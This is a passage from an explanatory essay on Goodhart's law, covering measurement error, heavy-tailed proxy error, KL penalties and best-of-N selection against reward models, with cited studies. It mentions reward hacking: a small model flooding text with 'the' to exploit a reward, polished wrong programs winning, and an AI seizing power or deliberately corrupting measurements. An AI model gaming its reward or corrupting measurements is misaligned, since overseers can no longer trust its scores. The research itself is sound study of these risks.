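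Over whole runs, the evidence that accuracy declines is weak. In three early runs on Banking77 with 16 selection questions, accuracy ended 5.4 points below where it started, but the difference was not statistically significant. The eight preregistered runs did not reproduce this loss. Their accuracy ended 0.6 points below the start, with a standard error of 0.7, while their scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points. A separate test of GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts, found a smaller decline. With 16 questions, the reported gain on GSM8K was 6.2 points, but accuracy fell by 0.9 points, with a standard error of 0.3.

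*PACE* (2026), which proposes a stricter test for accepting changes, warns that the simple rule's false acceptances compound every round. In Hu and Tang's preregistered runs with 16 questions, the overstatement grew, but more and more slowly. Measured relative to the starting instruction, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. One possible reason is that these runs reused the same selection questions. An instruction accepted partly by luck keeps its inflated score, which later rewrites have to beat. This would make the error grow more slowly, though it might also keep out real improvements. Hu and Tang did not isolate the mechanism.

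Stricter acceptance rules did not improve the final results of whole runs. On TREC with 16 questions, runs that used a conventional significance test had 7.4 points less real gain for the smaller model and 12.3 points less for the larger one than runs that kept any change that scored better. The test blocked many useful changes as well as harmful ones.

Scoring the first and current instructions on only 64 questions that the system never used for selection removed the reports' average overstatement, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Like cross-fitting, this check needs fresh measurements of V, which exist here because every question has a known right answer.

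## Does error take over when optimization is pushed to the limit?

In 2022 Worley restated the argument in terms of control systems, such as thermostats. A controller acts on U, a measurement of the true state, V, of the thing it controls. Every real measurement has some error, X, which influences what the controller does to V. Worley argued that under enough optimization pressure, the error "comes to dominate" the result. Worley called this "a bit handwavy" but was fairly sure of it, and thought people could contain the effect only by measuring better or optimizing less.

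The claim is false for an ordinary thermostat. Suppose a thermostat takes a reading every minute, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1 degree, and corrects a fraction k of the measured gap to its target. If nothing else disturbs the room, the variance of the temperature settles at k/(2 − k). With k = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.23 degrees, however long the thermostat runs. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high would leave the room two degrees too cold, and that gap would not grow either. Worley's conclusion requires an optimizer that keeps pushing U higher instead of holding it at a target.

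### Noisy counts and bribed surveyors

One commenter gave the example of reducing mosquitoes in the United States using noisy estimates for each county. Officials would spend too much in some counties and too little in others, but mosquito numbers would still fall. Extreme pressure to lower the count might lead officials to bribe the surveyors, which would improve the measured result, U, but not the true one, V.

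Worley answered that "error" covers all sources of error, including bribery. Another commenter replied that the wasted spending disappears as sensor noise shrinks to zero, but bribery remains possible. Noise of limited size also does limited damage, whereas bribery can make the error dominate.

This reply is right, and Worley's argument does shift from noise to misspecification. It is hard to deny that every measurement contains some error, since even a little noise counts. But error takes over only if the optimizer can also reach options with a very large X, and a little noise does not guarantee that. When someone asked where the error was in AlphaGo, an AI that plays Go, Worley again gave an example of misspecification. The designers might have forgotten to tell the system not to seize power as a way of getting better at Go.

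Worley is therefore wrong to equate Goodhart's curse with regressional Goodhart, the form that noise causes. Noise often does little harm, as in the two-normals example. Yudkowsky's broader curse includes more destructive errors, but imperfect measurement alone does not make them inevitable. Noise can still be harmful, depending on how common very large errors are and how they relate to V.

### Heavy and light tails

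Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model optimization as keeping only the options whose proxy score is at least t, then raising t without limit. E[V | U ≥ t] is the average true value of the options that pass. They assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average, and prove two results:

- With sufficiently heavy-tailed error, E[V | U ≥ t] falls back to E[V], the average over all options. X must be subexponential, which means that when two independent errors add up to something very large, one of them is almost always responsible. V must also have a much lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) must approach 0.
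- With sufficiently light-tailed error, E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit. P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) must approach 0, and V must have no upper bound.

An option with true value v passes only if its error is at least t − v, so each extra unit of V reduces the error it needs by one unit. With standard normal error, an error above 10 is about 40,000 times as likely as one above 11, so an extra unit of V makes an option far more likely to pass. With Pareto error, where P(X > x) = 1/x³, an error above 10 is only 1.33 times as likely as one above 11, and an error above 100 is only 1.03 times as likely as one above 101. A higher V then hardly affects whether an option passes, so the options that pass resemble the whole group.

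The table gives the share of good options among those that pass, in an example where half the options are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). Laplace error lies between the other two kinds because its tail shrinks by the same factor with every unit.

| Lowest score that passes (t) | Normal error | Laplace error | Pareto error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
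| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With Pareto error, the best cutoff is 2, which keeps 56% of all options. Any stricter cutoff gives a worse group.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that these three patterns hold more generally when V has an upper limit and X is independent of V. As N grows in best-of-N, the selected option's V approaches its highest possible value if the error is normal, levels off between the average and the highest value if the error is Laplace, and falls back to the average if the error is heavy-tailed.

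The decline can start early. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N with up to 65,536 candidates. With normal error, V kept rising. With lognormal or Student-t error, both heavy-tailed, V rose at first but in five of six cases began to fall after roughly 100 to 1,000 candidates. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a V spread evenly between 0 and 1, with error that has a power-law tail, like the Pareto distribution's. Its results suggest that even if U and V have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than about the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

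Kwa and colleagues call a return to the average "catastrophic Goodhart". One reader of the forum posts that led to the paper objected that ending up where you started isn't a catastrophe. The reply was that an alignment method that achieves nothing leaves an AI as unaligned as before, which could be disastrous if the AI is very capable.

### Penalizing large changes

Heavy tails can also defeat a common way of limiting optimization pressure. Developers often train a language model to score highly on a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. They penalize departures from the original model, measured by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one.

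Suppose the error has the Pareto distribution from the table. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds about 15 to the average proxy score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. Raising the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000 adds the same 15, with a divergence of about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy score, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If V is light-tailed, its average under such a policy stays close to its starting value. A quantilizer would prevent this because it limits how much the probability of each action can rise, while KL divergence measures only an average over actions.

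The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. To test whether it could, Kwa and colleagues trained a small language model on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The model produced text filled with "the", and its proxy score passed a billion. They note that capping the reward would have prevented this.

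The two real reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails, since their scores on text from an ordinary language model were roughly normal. Yet earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that true quality declined when people optimized hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors were not independent of V.

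### When the error depends on the true value

V may stop growing without limit if the error X is not independent of it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal, and X is normal with a standard deviation of 2 if V lies between −1 and 1, but is otherwise 0. The proxy is unbiased at every V and perfectly accurate for the best options, but very high scores nearly always come from the middling options, because only those have any error. The paper gives the limit of V as 0, but it should be 1, because very high scores are most likely at the top of that range. If X were normal with a standard deviation of 2 for every option, V would grow without limit, so making the proxy more accurate for the best options makes the final choice worse here.

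Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that dependence is not always harmful. Suppose V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and V varies more than X. For large t,

E[V | U > t] ≈ t(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

V therefore keeps growing. With a = 4 and b = 1, it grows by 0.80 per unit of t if V and X are independent, 0.71 if c is 1, and 1 if c is −1.

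In their second example, V has an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and X is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when V is smallest. Selecting for a high U then drives V towards 0, its lowest possible value. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², the average V at a cutoff of 100 is about 0.0001. If it falls as 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001. Lighter tails make V fall faster here, the opposite of what one would expect from the results for independent error.

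V can also fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every V, but its tail is heaviest for the worst options. As optimization increases, the highest scores then come from worse and worse options.

Even normal noise can do harm if it is larger for bad options. Suppose the error in the table's example has a standard deviation of 1 for good options and 2 for bad ones. Then 62% of the options that pass a cutoff of 1 are good, but only 0.5% of those that pass a cutoff of 5 are. Gui and colleagues prove that if V is bounded and the noise is normal, then as N grows, best-of-N settles on whichever value of V has the largest noise. If that value is below average, best-of-N eventually does worse than a random choice. In one of their simulations, V peaked at N = 4 and was below the random average by N = 512.

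These examples partly support Worley's concern about measurement error, since the result can be bad even when the estimates are unbiased. But they require particular relations between X and V, which error alone does not guarantee.

### Tests on real reward models

Gui and colleagues also looked for declines in real reward models, using five tasks where they could check whether an answer was correct. They tested 13 reward models on 32 answers to each question from language models released in 2024. In 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer. All six were on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

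Accuracy clearly rose and then fell with only one of the six reward models, Eurus-7B. It peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. With three others, best-of-N lowered accuracy from the start, and by N = 32 accuracy was 7.6 to 17.1 points lower than for a random answer. The evidence for a decline was weaker with the remaining two. The high-scoring wrong programs tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to have valid syntax and a description of what the function does.

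Gui and colleagues also had four reward models score 256 answers to each problem in two sets of math problems. They found no clear decline in accuracy when the reward models saw both question and answer. When the models saw only the answers, accuracy with one of them fell by 6 points between N = 4 and N = 256 on one set. The change in format may have caused this drop, because they found no clear decline when they hid the question but kept the usual format.

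Declines were rare, but these searches were small. Best-of-N depends mostly on the top 1/N of scores, so a test with 32 answers gives little evidence about the top millionth. Suppose a reward model's score is badly wrong for one answer in a million. With 1,000 candidates, this changes the expected V by at most 0.1% of its range. But if those rare errors are heavy-tailed, as N grows they eventually determine which answer wins, and V returns to its average. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite test of this kind can rule out a later decline.

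### Can people find the breaking point?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* bases its case for limiting optimization on a similar problem. The errors it treats as unavoidable have different sources: a model of limited size cannot represent the ideal solution exactly (approximation error), limited data does not fully represent the real world (estimation error), and training stops short of the best solution (optimization error). Nobody can write down V exactly, so nobody can measure the tail of X. Developers therefore cannot know in advance where further optimization starts to do harm. The paper suggests stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model.

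The errors the paper lists are not equally relevant to Goodhart's curse. Limited data and misspecification give training a new error to exploit. Approximation and optimization error only make a model worse at pursuing U, because, as the paper notes, they leave the objective unchanged. Showing that X cannot be zero also does not show that it has a dangerous tail. The paper considers harmful over-optimization a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in the many respects that the proxy leaves out. This is a reasonable worry, but the theorems behind it cover only particular distributions.

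Nobody can tell whether the proposed limit leaves a large enough safety margin without also knowing where the breaking point is. People can set a better limit where they can check V. Gui and colleagues used half of the questions to choose a cap on N and tested it on the other half. In the six combinations where the top answers were worse than average, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with always using N = 32. No similar test exists for human values as a whole.

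One participant in Worley's 2022 thread took a more hopeful view in a follow-up post. The post starts from a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which people value several things but an AI's proxy includes only some of them. If the AI can vary them all freely within a fixed budget, it reduces the omitted ones to their minimum, as in the earlier example of happiness and beauty. The participant argues that only a very capable AI could vary them so freely, because many things people value rise and fall together in the situations an AI can easily bring about.

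For any level of capability, then, there is a margin of error within which a proxy still leads to roughly what people want. The margin shrinks as AI improves, but AI may also get better at learning what people value, so the outcome depends on whether the proxy's error shrinks faster than the margin. The post does not predict which will shrink faster. It suggests looking for clues in existing optimizers, such as whether a market driven by profits and reviews produces the air conditioners people really want. A commenter replied that things can go wrong in more ways than they can go right, so the burden of proof is on those who expect value learning to keep up.

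Under the bound for rare misjudgments, if the search grows from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates, the share of badly misjudged options must fall tenfold to keep the same guarantee. But the bound assumes that candidates come from a fixed random process, so it doesn't cover an AI that causes errors deliberately, such as by working out how to bribe the surveyors.
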